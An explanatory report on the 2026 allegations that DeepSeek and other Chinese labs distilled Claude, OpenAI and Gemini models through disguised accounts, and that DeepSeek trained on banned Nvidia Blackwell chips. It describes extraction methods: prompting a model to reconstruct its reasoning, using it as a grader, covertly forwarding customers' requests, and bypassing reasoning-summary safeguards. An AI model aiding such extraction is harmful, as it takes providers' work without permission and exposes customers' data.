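# The February 2026 claims that DeepSeek distilled American AI models and trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell chips

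## Distillation, Nvidia's chips and the US rules in early 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's capabilities. It made the accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The same day, a senior Trump administration official separately claimed that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwells, the American company Nvidia's most advanced AI chips, which US rules keep out of China. Reuters reported the claim in *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026).

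DeepSeek is the only laboratory facing both charges. Anthropic accuses it of breaking the company's terms of service by distilling Anthropic's models, and the official accuses it of training on Nvidia chips banned under federal export controls.

### DeepSeek before and after the accusations

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, publishes the weights of its models (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone can download and run them. It released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. R1 is built on the same base model as V3 and writes out long reasoning before it answers. Its release unsettled stock markets because it came close to the best American models and seemed to have cost very little.

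The low cost figure for DeepSeek's V3 model comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), in which the company reported training V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about $5.6 million, at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour. That figure covers only V3's official training, not earlier research and experiments. The total number of chips DeepSeek owned can't be determined from the number used in one training run.

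Nvidia had designed the H800 for the Chinese market. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that Nvidia's technical support had helped DeepSeek achieve R1's performance on its H800s, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026).

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, two months after the accusations. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights, compared with V3's 671 billion. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company estimated that the model's reasoning ability was roughly three to six months behind that of the leading models of the time.

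### Three ways to learn from a stronger model

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs or judgements of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). When the teacher belongs to another company, the student's developer cannot look inside it, so they open an account, send prompts and keep the replies. Anthropic counts this activity in exchanges, each consisting of a prompt and its reply.

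The simplest way to use those exchanges is to copy the answers. The developer sends the teacher many questions or coding tasks, stores the replies, and trains the student to produce the same text from the same prompt. The replies replace example answers that human experts would otherwise have to write.

An answer alone shows little of how to reach it, so a developer may prefer to copy the teacher model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought. A student model trained on worked solutions picks up habits such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach. DeepSeek used a model from its own R1 series to teach V3 this way, and wrote in the *Technical Report* that V3's reasoning improved notably. If a service doesn't show its model's reasoning, a developer can prompt the model to reconstruct it. Anthropic described prompts that told Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished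 answer and write it out step by step.

With grading, the student's training data need not include any of the teacher's prose. The student writes several answers to one question, the teacher scores them, often against a rubric (a list of criteria), and reinforcement learning makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives DeepSeek's formula for using scores in training. For a group of *G* answers with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, each answer gets an "advantage"

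$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, the spread of the scores. Training pushes the model towards answers with a positive advantage and away from those with a negative one. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question.

The scores do not have to come from a teacher. In mathematics and programming, software can compare the final number with the known solution or run the code against tests, and DeepSeek relied on such checks for R1's reasoning training. A strong model's judgement is more useful on open-ended questions, where no such check exists. For those, DeepSeek had V3 judge pairs of candidate answers, four times per pair, with the order assigned at random. It kept 66,000 pairs with a clear preference and trained a separate grading model on them.

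In its 23 February story, Reuters explained distillation as having an older, more powerful model evaluate a newer model's answers. That explanation covers grading but leaves out the copying of answers and of reasoning, which Anthropic also described. Anthropic's definition, training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one, covers all three.

Laboratories distil their own models routinely and lawfully. A small model that learns from a large one can do much of the same work and costs less to run. Guo and colleagues found that small models distilled from R1 reasoned better than the ordinary versions of the same models. For V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into one model by training it to match their probabilities for each next word more closely. That method needs the teacher model's probabilities for every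 word in its vocabulary. A laboratory has these for its own models, but a customer of another company's service usually gets only text.

Distilling a model through another company's service raises the question of permission. A company's terms of service can forbid customers to train competing models on its replies, and Anthropic alleges a breach of its terms. Anthropic also doesn't sell commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, citing national security. A DeepSeek engineer therefore could not hold a legitimate commercial account, whatever the prompts were for. The US government calls distillation that breaks a company's terms through disguised access "adversarial distillation".

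Similarity between two models is weak evidence of any of this, because a model can learn from another's answers on public web pages without its developer having an account. DeepSeek says V3's base model was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of those pages contained many answers written by models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

### Why the number and kind of chips matter

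Training a language model takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. V3's full training took 2.788 million hours of H800 time, or about 318 years on a single chip. DeepSeek ran 2,048 chips in parallel and finished the main phase in under two months, at 3.7 days per trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

V3's main training phase used 14.8 trillion tokens, and V4-Pro's used 33 trillion. V4-Pro also uses more weights to process each token, 49 billion against V3's 37 billion. Computation grows roughly with the number of tokens multiplied by the weights used per token, so V4-Pro needed about three times as much as V3. On V3's cluster, at V3's speed, that would take a little over five months, not counting failed runs or side experiments. This is slow for a company competing with other AI developers, but it is possible, so the arithmetic alone does not establish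 which chips DeepSeek used. Competitors have far more chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, lists Alibaba, ByteDance, Google, xAI and Meta among the companies with tens or even hundreds of thousands of AI chips in their training clusters.

Thousands of chips work well together only if they can exchange results quickly. V3 and V4 consist largely of small sub-networks, or "experts", spread over many chips. Each token goes to only a few experts, so data constantly moves between chips. Slow data transfer is the main weakness of the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 whose links between neighbouring chips carry 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900 to comply with US rules.

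To work around the weakness, DeepSeek's engineers fitted every eight-chip server with eight fast network cards and restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. Their network could in theory have joined 16,384 chips, but they deployed just over two thousand. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to "policy and regulatory constraints", presumably meaning the American controls.

The H100, the H800 and the stronger H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips. Blackwell, the next generation, includes the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300. Each Blackwell chip is faster by itself, but for models like DeepSeek's much of the gain comes from faster connections between chips. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system connects 72 chips at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, compared with 50 for the kind of network card in DeepSeek's Hopper cluster. Zhao and colleagues calculated that this could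 cut V3's shortest possible time per token when generating text from 14.76 milliseconds to 0.82, raising its maximum speed from 67 tokens a second to about 1,200.

They call the Blackwell figure purely theoretical, and it applies to generating text, not to the main phase of training. It is still relevant to training because in reinforcement learning the student model has to generate a great many answers, which are then graded. Blackwell also has built-in support for compact number formats in which each small block of numbers has its own scale. On Hopper, DeepSeek had to handle that scaling in separate steps, which took extra time.

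### What the rules allowed in February 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls on chips and requires exporters to get a licence to ship certain chips to certain destinations. It can keep a chip out of a country without a formal ban by adopting a "presumption of denial", meaning it expects to refuse licence applications. This policy applied to Blackwell shipments to China in February 2026, and it is what journalists mean when they call the chip barred.

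The controls on AI chips date from October 2022. Nvidia then made chips for China that fell just below the limits, including the H800, and in October 2023 the bureau changed the limits to cover these too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). H800s that reached China before that change were lawful purchases. Together, the 2022 and 2023 rules also covered the H100 and Blackwell, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

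Under President Trump, the US rules on selling Nvidia's chips to China changed several times in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia it needed a licence even for the H20, a further weakened Hopper chip made for China. By August it was granting those licences in return for 15% of the revenue. On 11 August Trump suggested he might allow a reduced Blackwell for China, telling reporters "take 30 per cent to 50 per cent off of it", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump opens door to sales of version of Nvidia’s next-gen AI chips* (2025).

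Trump had reversed himself by early November. He told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that "we will not let anybody have them other than the United States", referring to the most advanced chips (The Washington Times, 2025). Taken literally, this would have shut out American allies as well, and S&P Global (2025) found later that month that industry and policy experts did not know whether or how the government would enforce it. For China, the remark ended the possibility he had raised in August, and Blackwell remained barred under the bureau's existing rules.

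On 8 December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to "approved customers" in China, according to Fortune (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January 2026, sets out the terms. The bureau reviews licence applications case by case if a chip's "total processing performance" is under 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance combines the speed of a chip's arithmetic with the length of the numbers it handles. The H200 is below both limits, but Blackwell's data-centre chips are not, so the presumption of denial continued to apply to them.

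The rule also requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips, limits shipments to China and Macau to half the number sold for use in the United States, and requires the Chinese buyer to screen its own customers. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that sales on these terms would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

By late February, no H200 chips had been sold to China. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026) reports that Nvidia had not accepted the customer-screening requirement as the government had drafted it. On 24 February, the day after the two accusations, a member of Congress asked David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, about H200 sales to China. Reuters' *Shipments of Nvidia H200 AI chips to China remain stalled* (2026) quotes his answer: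 "My understanding is that none so far." *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of Nvidia's annual report, says that the company received a licence that month for small amounts of H200s, but did not know whether China would let them in. Chinese laboratories therefore could not lawfully import Blackwells at the time and, in practice, could not import new H200s either.

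### Where a chip goes and who uses it

All these rules apply to shipments of chips, but a laboratory in China can also rent chips in another country and train its models on them over the internet, which is known as remote access. The investor Stephen Wu said in a Straits Times report that US controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". He gave the example of a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, that holds its Nvidia chips in full compliance "while a customer in Shenzhen logs in".

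Wu's account is slightly too simple, because the bureau also presumes denial when the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore cannot count on buying Blackwells for use in Johor. An exporter seeking an H200 licence must also list the remote users who are in China or belong to Chinese companies. A Malaysian-owned data centre that lawfully buys chips and rents them out is a different case. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted Chinese use of such centres, but the Trump administration withdrew it, as the Congressional Research Service notes. In early 2026 Congress was increasingly interested in limiting remote access, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

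The claim that DeepSeek trained on Blackwells could refer to quite different events. The official said the chips were in a DeepSeek data centre in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. If that is right, somebody got them past the shipment rules, perhaps by diversion, in which a controlled chip is sold in a way that looks lawful and then sent on to a forbidden destination. If DeepSeek instead rented Blackwells from a foreign company in Southeast Asia, it could have trained the same model on the same kind of chip without a forbidden shipment.

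## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google alleged about distillation

OpenAI and Google each complained publicly about distillation on 12 February, and Anthropic followed with a post on 23 February. OpenAI singled out DeepSeek in a memo, but news accounts of the memo give no figure for how much DeepSeek took. Google gave a figure but did not name anyone. Most of the later argument starts from Anthropic's post because only Anthropic gave figures for named companies.

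### OpenAI's memo and Google's report

In a memo to the House committee on China, which Moolenaar chairs, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. According to Reuters' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* (2026), OpenAI said it had observed accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" getting around its access restrictions, including through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. It also said it knew that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs automatically for distillation.

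OpenAI worded some of this cautiously. According to Bloomberg's account, carried by the Taipei Times, an internal review "suggests" the claim about employees' accounts. Defense One (2026) quotes OpenAI describing its evidence as "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek", which leaves open whether the attempts succeeded. FDD, a Washington research institute, was less cautious the next day, when it published a brief titled *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026).

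The memo also blamed "several major Chinese LLM providers" (makers of large language models) and some university laboratories, according to *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Yusuf Mahmood's April 2026 testimony to the same committee. Mahmood adds that, according to OpenAI, distillers now use its models to filter training data and imitate human feedback as well as to write answers. Imitating feedback amounts to distillation by grading, which Anthropic also described.

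OpenAI had been accusing DeepSeek of distillation for a year. Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without authorisation. That April, months before it received OpenAI's memo, the House committee concluded that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used unlawful distillation to create R1. The committee relied partly on meetings with American industry leaders, who argued that DeepSeek employees had used aliases and international banking channels to buy "dozens" of accounts, as CyberScoop reported.

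Google's complaint is narrower. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini, Google's model. Gemini normally shows customers only a summary of its reasoning, and the senders tried to make it write out the reasoning in full. Google inferred from the range of questions that they wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the full reasoning.

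Google attributed this kind of extraction to researchers and to private companies "all over the world", without naming a company or a country. Elsewhere in the same report, it does name China, linking several Chinese hacking groups to other misuse of Gemini. Mahmood nevertheless cited this report as his source when he told the committee that Google had accused Chinese companies of distillation attacks.

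### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each share in this table is a laboratory's minimum figure divided by the sum of the three minimums, 16.55 million.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Share | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 0.9% | Reasoning on varied tasks; grading answers against rubrics; rewording politically sensitive queries |
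| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 20.5% | Agentic reasoning (working through a task in many steps with little supervision) and tool use; coding and data analysis; agents that operate a computer; computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 78.5% | Agentic coding; using and coordinating software tools |

DeepSeek is the best-known of the three and comes first in Anthropic's post, but it accounts for about 1% of the alleged exchanges. MiniMax made roughly 87 times as many. These shares are approximate because each figure is a minimum, but DeepSeek's true number would have to be more than double the stated one to reach 2%. DeepSeek's alleged campaign was only 50% larger than the single campaign Google described.

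These counts include only what Anthropic detected, so DeepSeek's small total could mean light use or good concealment. Anthropic gave no dates for any of the three campaigns, so daily rates cannot be calculated. It also did not say how the 24,000 accounts were divided among the laboratories, except that Moonshot used hundreds. News stories that mention DeepSeek and 24,000 accounts in one sentence can wrongly suggest that DeepSeek used all of them.

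### What DeepSeek allegedly wanted from Claude

Anthropic alleges three uses, and doesn't say how the 150,000 exchanges divide among them.

One was to produce written reasoning by having Claude reconstruct the steps behind a finished answer. These steps may not match how any model actually reached the answer, but they can still serve as training data because training the student model requires only a plausible route from question to answer.

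Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, using it as a "reward model", the part of a reinforcement learning system that turns an answer into a score. Claude's scores would then go into DeepSeek's formula. DeepSeek had already used its own V3 as a judge when it trained R1, so switching to a stronger model would have been a small technical change.

Anthropic says DeepSeek also used Claude to generate "censorship-safe alternatives" to queries about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, "likely" to train its own models to steer conversations away from such topics. Anthropic could see the prompts but had to guess their purpose. The guess fits the behavior of DeepSeek's chatbot, which OpenAI had pointed out in its memo censors answers about Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square massacre. But DeepSeek could have trained its chatbot to do that without Claude.

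### How Anthropic attributed the accounts

Anthropic says it relied on IP addresses (the network addresses that requests come from), request metadata (technical details sent with a prompt, separate from its text), signs in the infrastructure behind the accounts and, in some cases, reports from industry partners that had seen the same actors on their own platforms. For DeepSeek, it also cites shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing, which it interpreted as signs that requests were being spread over many accounts to get more replies and avoid detection.

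Shared payments and timing are good evidence that one operator ran many accounts, but they don't identify the operator. Anthropic says that laboratories reach Claude through commercial resellers, and that one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. A reseller with DeepSeek among its clients could use the same payment cards and regular timing for accounts that DeepSeek never used. IP addresses have a similar weakness when a laboratory reaches Claude through an intermediary.

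The case against DeepSeek in particular therefore depends mostly on the metadata. Anthropic says the metadata let it trace the accounts to specific researchers at the laboratory. If that is right, it is far stronger evidence than timing, because it connects the prompts to DeepSeek's employees. But Anthropic did not name the researchers, explain which details identified them, or say how many of the 150,000 exchanges it could trace to each. What it published is consistent with either a company-wide programme or a few researchers acting on their own initiative.

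Outsiders can check slightly more of the claims about Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic says the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that the timing of MiniMax's campaign matched the company's public product roadmap. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anyone can look up the profiles, roadmap and release date, but only Anthropic can see the traffic it compared them with.

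Anthropic kept the rest of its evidence private, including the account records, the addresses, the original prompts and the partners' identities. The sample prompt in its post is an approximation. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it published only a description of that evidence. It had an understandable reason to withhold details, because a list of the signals it looks for would help distillers avoid them. It said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and "relevant authorities", who could then check part of the work.

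Anthropic attributed all three campaigns with "high confidence", without giving a probability. This applied only to who was behind the accounts. The claim that DeepSeek meant to train on the replies is an inference from the prompts. It is a reasonable one, because ordinary customers rarely send tens of thousands of variations on one narrow request. Whether DeepSeek then trained a model on the replies is a separate question, and in February Anthropic named no DeepSeek model that had learned from Claude.

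OpenAI's memo gives Anthropic's account some support, because each company has its own records and both describe DeepSeek staff disguising their access to American models. According to ASIS International, executives from both companies later told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that they had detected such activity from China. But the two accounts may not be fully independent, because Anthropic was exchanging information with other laboratories, which it did not name. Both companies also charge for models that compete with ones DeepSeek gives away, and Anthropic used its post to argue for export controls.

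The claims gain little support from being repeated by others, who had only the companies' own readings of their records to rely on. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026), for example, cited OpenAI's letter, Google's report and Anthropic's post when she testified to the Senate in April.

### Larger numbers in September

Anthropic widened its accusations in June, when it told the Senate that Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, Anthropic said it had disrupted further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February, and gave totals for five of them. The daily averages below are those totals divided by the number of days, and for Alibaba and Moonshot they assume activity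 throughout May, June and July.

| Laboratory | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

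By these figures, DeepSeek made about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. It made more than three times as many exchanges per day as Moonshot, which had made far more than DeepSeek in the February figures. This suggests that DeepSeek was a heavier user of Claude than it appeared from the first post, at least after V4's release in April.

The February and September counts may not measure the same thing, though. Anthropic now alleges that DeepSeek picked out customers who were using its models through outside coding tools, secretly sent some of their requests to Claude Opus, and collected the exchanges for training. Some of the 12.1 million exchanges may therefore have begun as customers' questions, whereas in February Anthropic described prompts that DeepSeek had written for distillation. Anthropic does not say how many were of each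 kind.

Anthropic supports the allegation with examples from the forwarded requests. In one, an employee of a Chinese technology company had given DeepSeek internal documents about a flagship AI programme. In another, an IT operator was working with data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry, and the requests exposed working passwords for a government database. These examples also come from Anthropic's records, but a customer who kept the original conversation could, in principle, compare it with what Anthropic received.

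Anthropic also says DeepSeek bypassed a safeguard that gives customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning. If so, DeepSeek was by then collecting Claude's actual reasoning instead of reconstructions of it.

Counting exchanges can also miss a good deal. Anthropic says that laboratories also buy saved conversations from resellers, and that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, did this. Those conversations would not show up as the buyer's own traffic. The September disclosure includes no total for MiniMax, the heaviest user in February. Anthropic alleges instead that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect customers' prompts and the American models' replies.

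Anthropic also found that some of the accounts it had attributed to Alibaba were carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. It evidently believes it can separate one laboratory's traffic from another's within the same accounts, but again it did not publish how. It named Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 as models that had learned from Claude, but it named no DeepSeek model. It neither corrected the February figures nor released the records behind them.

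In early September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies alleged that DeepSeek had run an organised campaign since late 2024 to generate training data for R1. According to CyberScoop, they called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The advisory adds some support to the American companies' claims, because an intelligence agency can have sources that Anthropic lacks. But Caixin Global describes OpenAI and Anthropic as leading champions of the investigation, so it is hard to judge how much support it adds.

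The advisory and Anthropic's disclosure differ in some details. The agencies alleged that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's top generally available model at the time. Anthropic's account of Moonshot names only Opus, and it says a different laboratory, Zhipu, targeted Fable and gave up. The two documents could be describing different periods, but the discrepancy is a reason not to treat the advisory as simple confirmation of Anthropic's findings.

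### The replies

DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's memo. None of the three companies Anthropic accused in February appears to have published a detailed answer. DeepSeek's closest response is its earlier account of V3's training data, which addresses the older allegation about R1 but not whether its researchers held disguised Claude accounts.

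The Chinese government has been more forthcoming. In April the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of running "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns in a memo, and the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. In September China's commerce ministry said the American officials' accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Both replies were to the US government and addressed the accusations in general terms.

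The ministry's legal point has some support. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin that the American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. A lawsuit would probably have required Anthropic to show a court its account records and metadata, which DeepSeek could then have challenged.

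## What a Trump administration official told Reuters about Blackwell chips

The claim about Blackwell chips came from a single senior Trump administration official, whom Reuters did not name, whereas Anthropic published its accusation under its own name. Reuters paraphrased nearly everything the official said. Its first story quoted the official directly only once, and that quotation, "we're not shipping Blackwells to China", describes American policy rather than anything DeepSeek did.

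The official declined to say how the US government had received its information or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, Reuters reported. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the official was relying on intercepted messages, an informant, satellite images or earlier press reports, or whether anyone broke the law. Reuters first wrote that the training "could represent a violation" of export controls. Two days later, in *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say* (2026), Reuters wrote that it "appears to violate" them, though the agency had reported nothing new about how DeepSeek obtained the chips.

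Reuters did not report the number of chips, the dates of the training, or whether all of the training or only part of it used Blackwells.

### Six claims and how to test them

The official's account contains several claims, and Reuters worded some much more firmly than others.

| Claim | How Reuters worded it | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek trained its latest model on Blackwells | As a plain statement by the official | Traces in the model's weights; DeepSeek's computing records |
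| The chips are in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia | "likely" | An inspection; shipping records; chips that report their location |
| DeepSeek will remove technical signs of American chips | The US "believes" it will; two days later, it "may seek to" | A search for such signs in the released model |
| DeepSeek will say it used Huawei's chips | As a plan, on 25 February | DeepSeek's statements at release |
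| The model relied on distilling models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | "likely" | The American companies' account records; DeepSeek's training data |
| DeepSeek will release the model soon | "as soon as next week" | The release date |

The claim about training is the firmest, and outsiders could eventually test it because DeepSeek published V4's weights. In November, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported that those weights contain patterns matching Blackwell chips. The analysis cannot show where the chips were, so it does not test the claim about Inner Mongolia.

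The official did not name a town or a building. Journalists have since described a data centre that DeepSeek is building in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia. Part of it could be running by late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. That is too late for the site to have trained a model that DeepSeek released in April 2026. The official may have meant a different site, possibly a smaller one, but nobody has publicly identified it.

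The official predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of American chips but did not explain what those signs were. This made the official's account harder to disprove. If experts had examined V4 and found no trace of Nvidia hardware, a believer in the account could have replied that DeepSeek had removed it. If the November analysis is right, DeepSeek left at least one trace in place, perhaps because it did not expect anyone to be able to read it.

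The official went further than the companies had on distillation by linking it to DeepSeek's upcoming V4 model. The official also named Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, among the American developers whose models DeepSeek had probably used. Reuters reported no evidence for either claim.

The release date is the easiest claim to check. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* reported that DeepSeek released V4 on Friday 24 April. That was 60 days after the official spoke. The phrase "as soon as next week" allows for a delay, and Reuters' sentence leaves it unclear whether the estimate came from the official. Reuters noted on 25 February that the release had been expected around the Lunar New Year holiday, so other forecasts had already proved wrong.

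The missed release date only slightly weakens the chip claim, because someone could know how DeepSeek had trained a model without knowing when it planned to release it. But the delay makes the claim harder to test. DeepSeek had two more months to continue training, possibly on other chips, so the weights it published in April may differ from those of the model the official described.

### Huawei's part in V4

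Huawei, the Chinese technology company, sells AI processors called Ascend that compete with Nvidia's. The official's prediction that DeepSeek would credit Huawei's chips appeared only in the second Reuters story, on 25 February. The prediction seems to have come true. When V4 came out, Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend processors to train the model.

This is weaker support for the official than it looks. The prediction implied that the Huawei story would be a cover, but a company that really had trained its model on Huawei's chips would have said the same thing. Anyone who followed DeepSeek could also have guessed that it would mention Huawei. The Beijing news outlet 36Kr, translated in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek-V4*, linked V4's delay partly to DeepSeek's work to move its training software from Nvidia's chips to Ascend.

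On release day, Huawei confirmed only that its newest computing cluster could support V4, and a cluster can run a model it wasn't used to train. Harici, a Turkish news site, noted that it remained unclear how much DeepSeek had used Huawei's chips rather than Nvidia's in training.

DeepSeek may well have used both Huawei and Nvidia chips. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model*, the Wall Street Journal learned from insiders that DeepSeek had tried chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers in 2025. The results were not good enough, so it switched to allegedly smuggled Nvidia chips for "some training tasks". If that account is right, DeepSeek could truthfully say that it had used Huawei's chips without mentioning Nvidia's, and the official's statement that it trained the model on Blackwells would be true but incomplete.

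The 25 February story was mainly about early access to V4. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a head start of several weeks to make the model run well on their processors. It had not shown the model to Nvidia or to AMD, the other large American maker of AI chips. Developers normally share major models with both companies before release, and DeepSeek had previously worked closely with Nvidia's technical staff.

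Reuters could not determine why DeepSeek had changed its practice. Ben Bajarin, who runs the research firm Creative Strategies, thought the change was probably part of a Chinese government strategy to keep American hardware and models at a disadvantage in China. He expected little effect on Nvidia and AMD because most businesses do not run DeepSeek's models, and because AI coding tools have cut the time needed to adapt software to a chip "from months to weeks". Nvidia and AMD declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Huawei did not respond.

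Huawei's early access to V4 is compatible with the official's claim, because a laboratory could train a model on Blackwells and still want its Chinese customers to run it on Huawei's Ascend chips. The chipmakers received V4 to prepare their processors to run it, after DeepSeek had done at least most of the training. A laboratory that had obtained Nvidia's chips illegally might even have an extra reason to keep Nvidia away from its software, though no source offers evidence that this was DeepSeek's motive.

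### The Information's report in December 2025

The Information, an American technology news site, made the Blackwell claim more than two months before the official did. It reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on "several thousand" Blackwells, citing six unnamed people with knowledge of the matter.

Unlike the official, these people described how the chips had reached China. They said smugglers sent the servers to data centres in countries that were allowed to buy them, then took the servers apart and imported the pieces. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) adds that companies that develop server equipment inspected the installations before the servers were dismantled. The Decoder, also summarising The Information, describes dealers who moved the hardware through customs under false pretences and reassembled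 it in Chinese facilities. They reportedly chose eight-chip servers, which are easier to transport and maintain than larger systems.

The quantity is plausible, since it exceeds the number of slower chips on which DeepSeek had trained V3.

Nvidia replied that it had not "seen any substantiation or received tips of 'phantom data centers'" built to deceive it and its manufacturing partners, then dismantled and rebuilt elsewhere. It said such smuggling "seems far-fetched" but that it would pursue any tip. Gizmodo called this "a very specific denial". Nvidia disputed the route that The Information had described but did not claim to know that DeepSeek had no Blackwells. It also had a commercial reason to doubt the story, because proof of large-scale smuggling would strengthen the case for tighter limits on its sales.

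The two accounts agree on the central point but give different details. Only The Information gave a quantity and a route. The location in China came from the official and does not appear in the published summaries of The Information's article. The official's account would be valuable corroboration if it were based on separate evidence, such as intelligence reports, but the official may have been relying on The Information's article or on some of the same six people.

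Reuters called the news "not previously reported" in an early version of its story, which Deccan Herald published. In the later version, it credited The Information with the smuggling report and described itself as the first to report the US government's "confirmation" of it. "Confirmation" is too strong a word for a statement by one unnamed official who withheld the evidence, especially since the department in charge of export controls had not commented.

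### The responses

Nvidia, which had called the December report far-fetched, declined to comment on the official's claim. The Commerce Department and DeepSeek did not respond. The Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that Beijing opposes "overstretching the concept of national security" and politicising trade and technology. The embassy neither confirmed nor denied that DeepSeek had the chips.

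The next day, a Reuters journalist asked Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, whether the claim was accurate and whether Chinese companies could use Blackwells without violating the controls. She replied, "I'm not familiar with what you mentioned," and added that China had often stated its position on American chip exports. Later in the briefing, the news agency AFP asked her about Anthropic's accusation, and she said she was not familiar with that either. Both exchanges appear in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 24, 2026* (2026).

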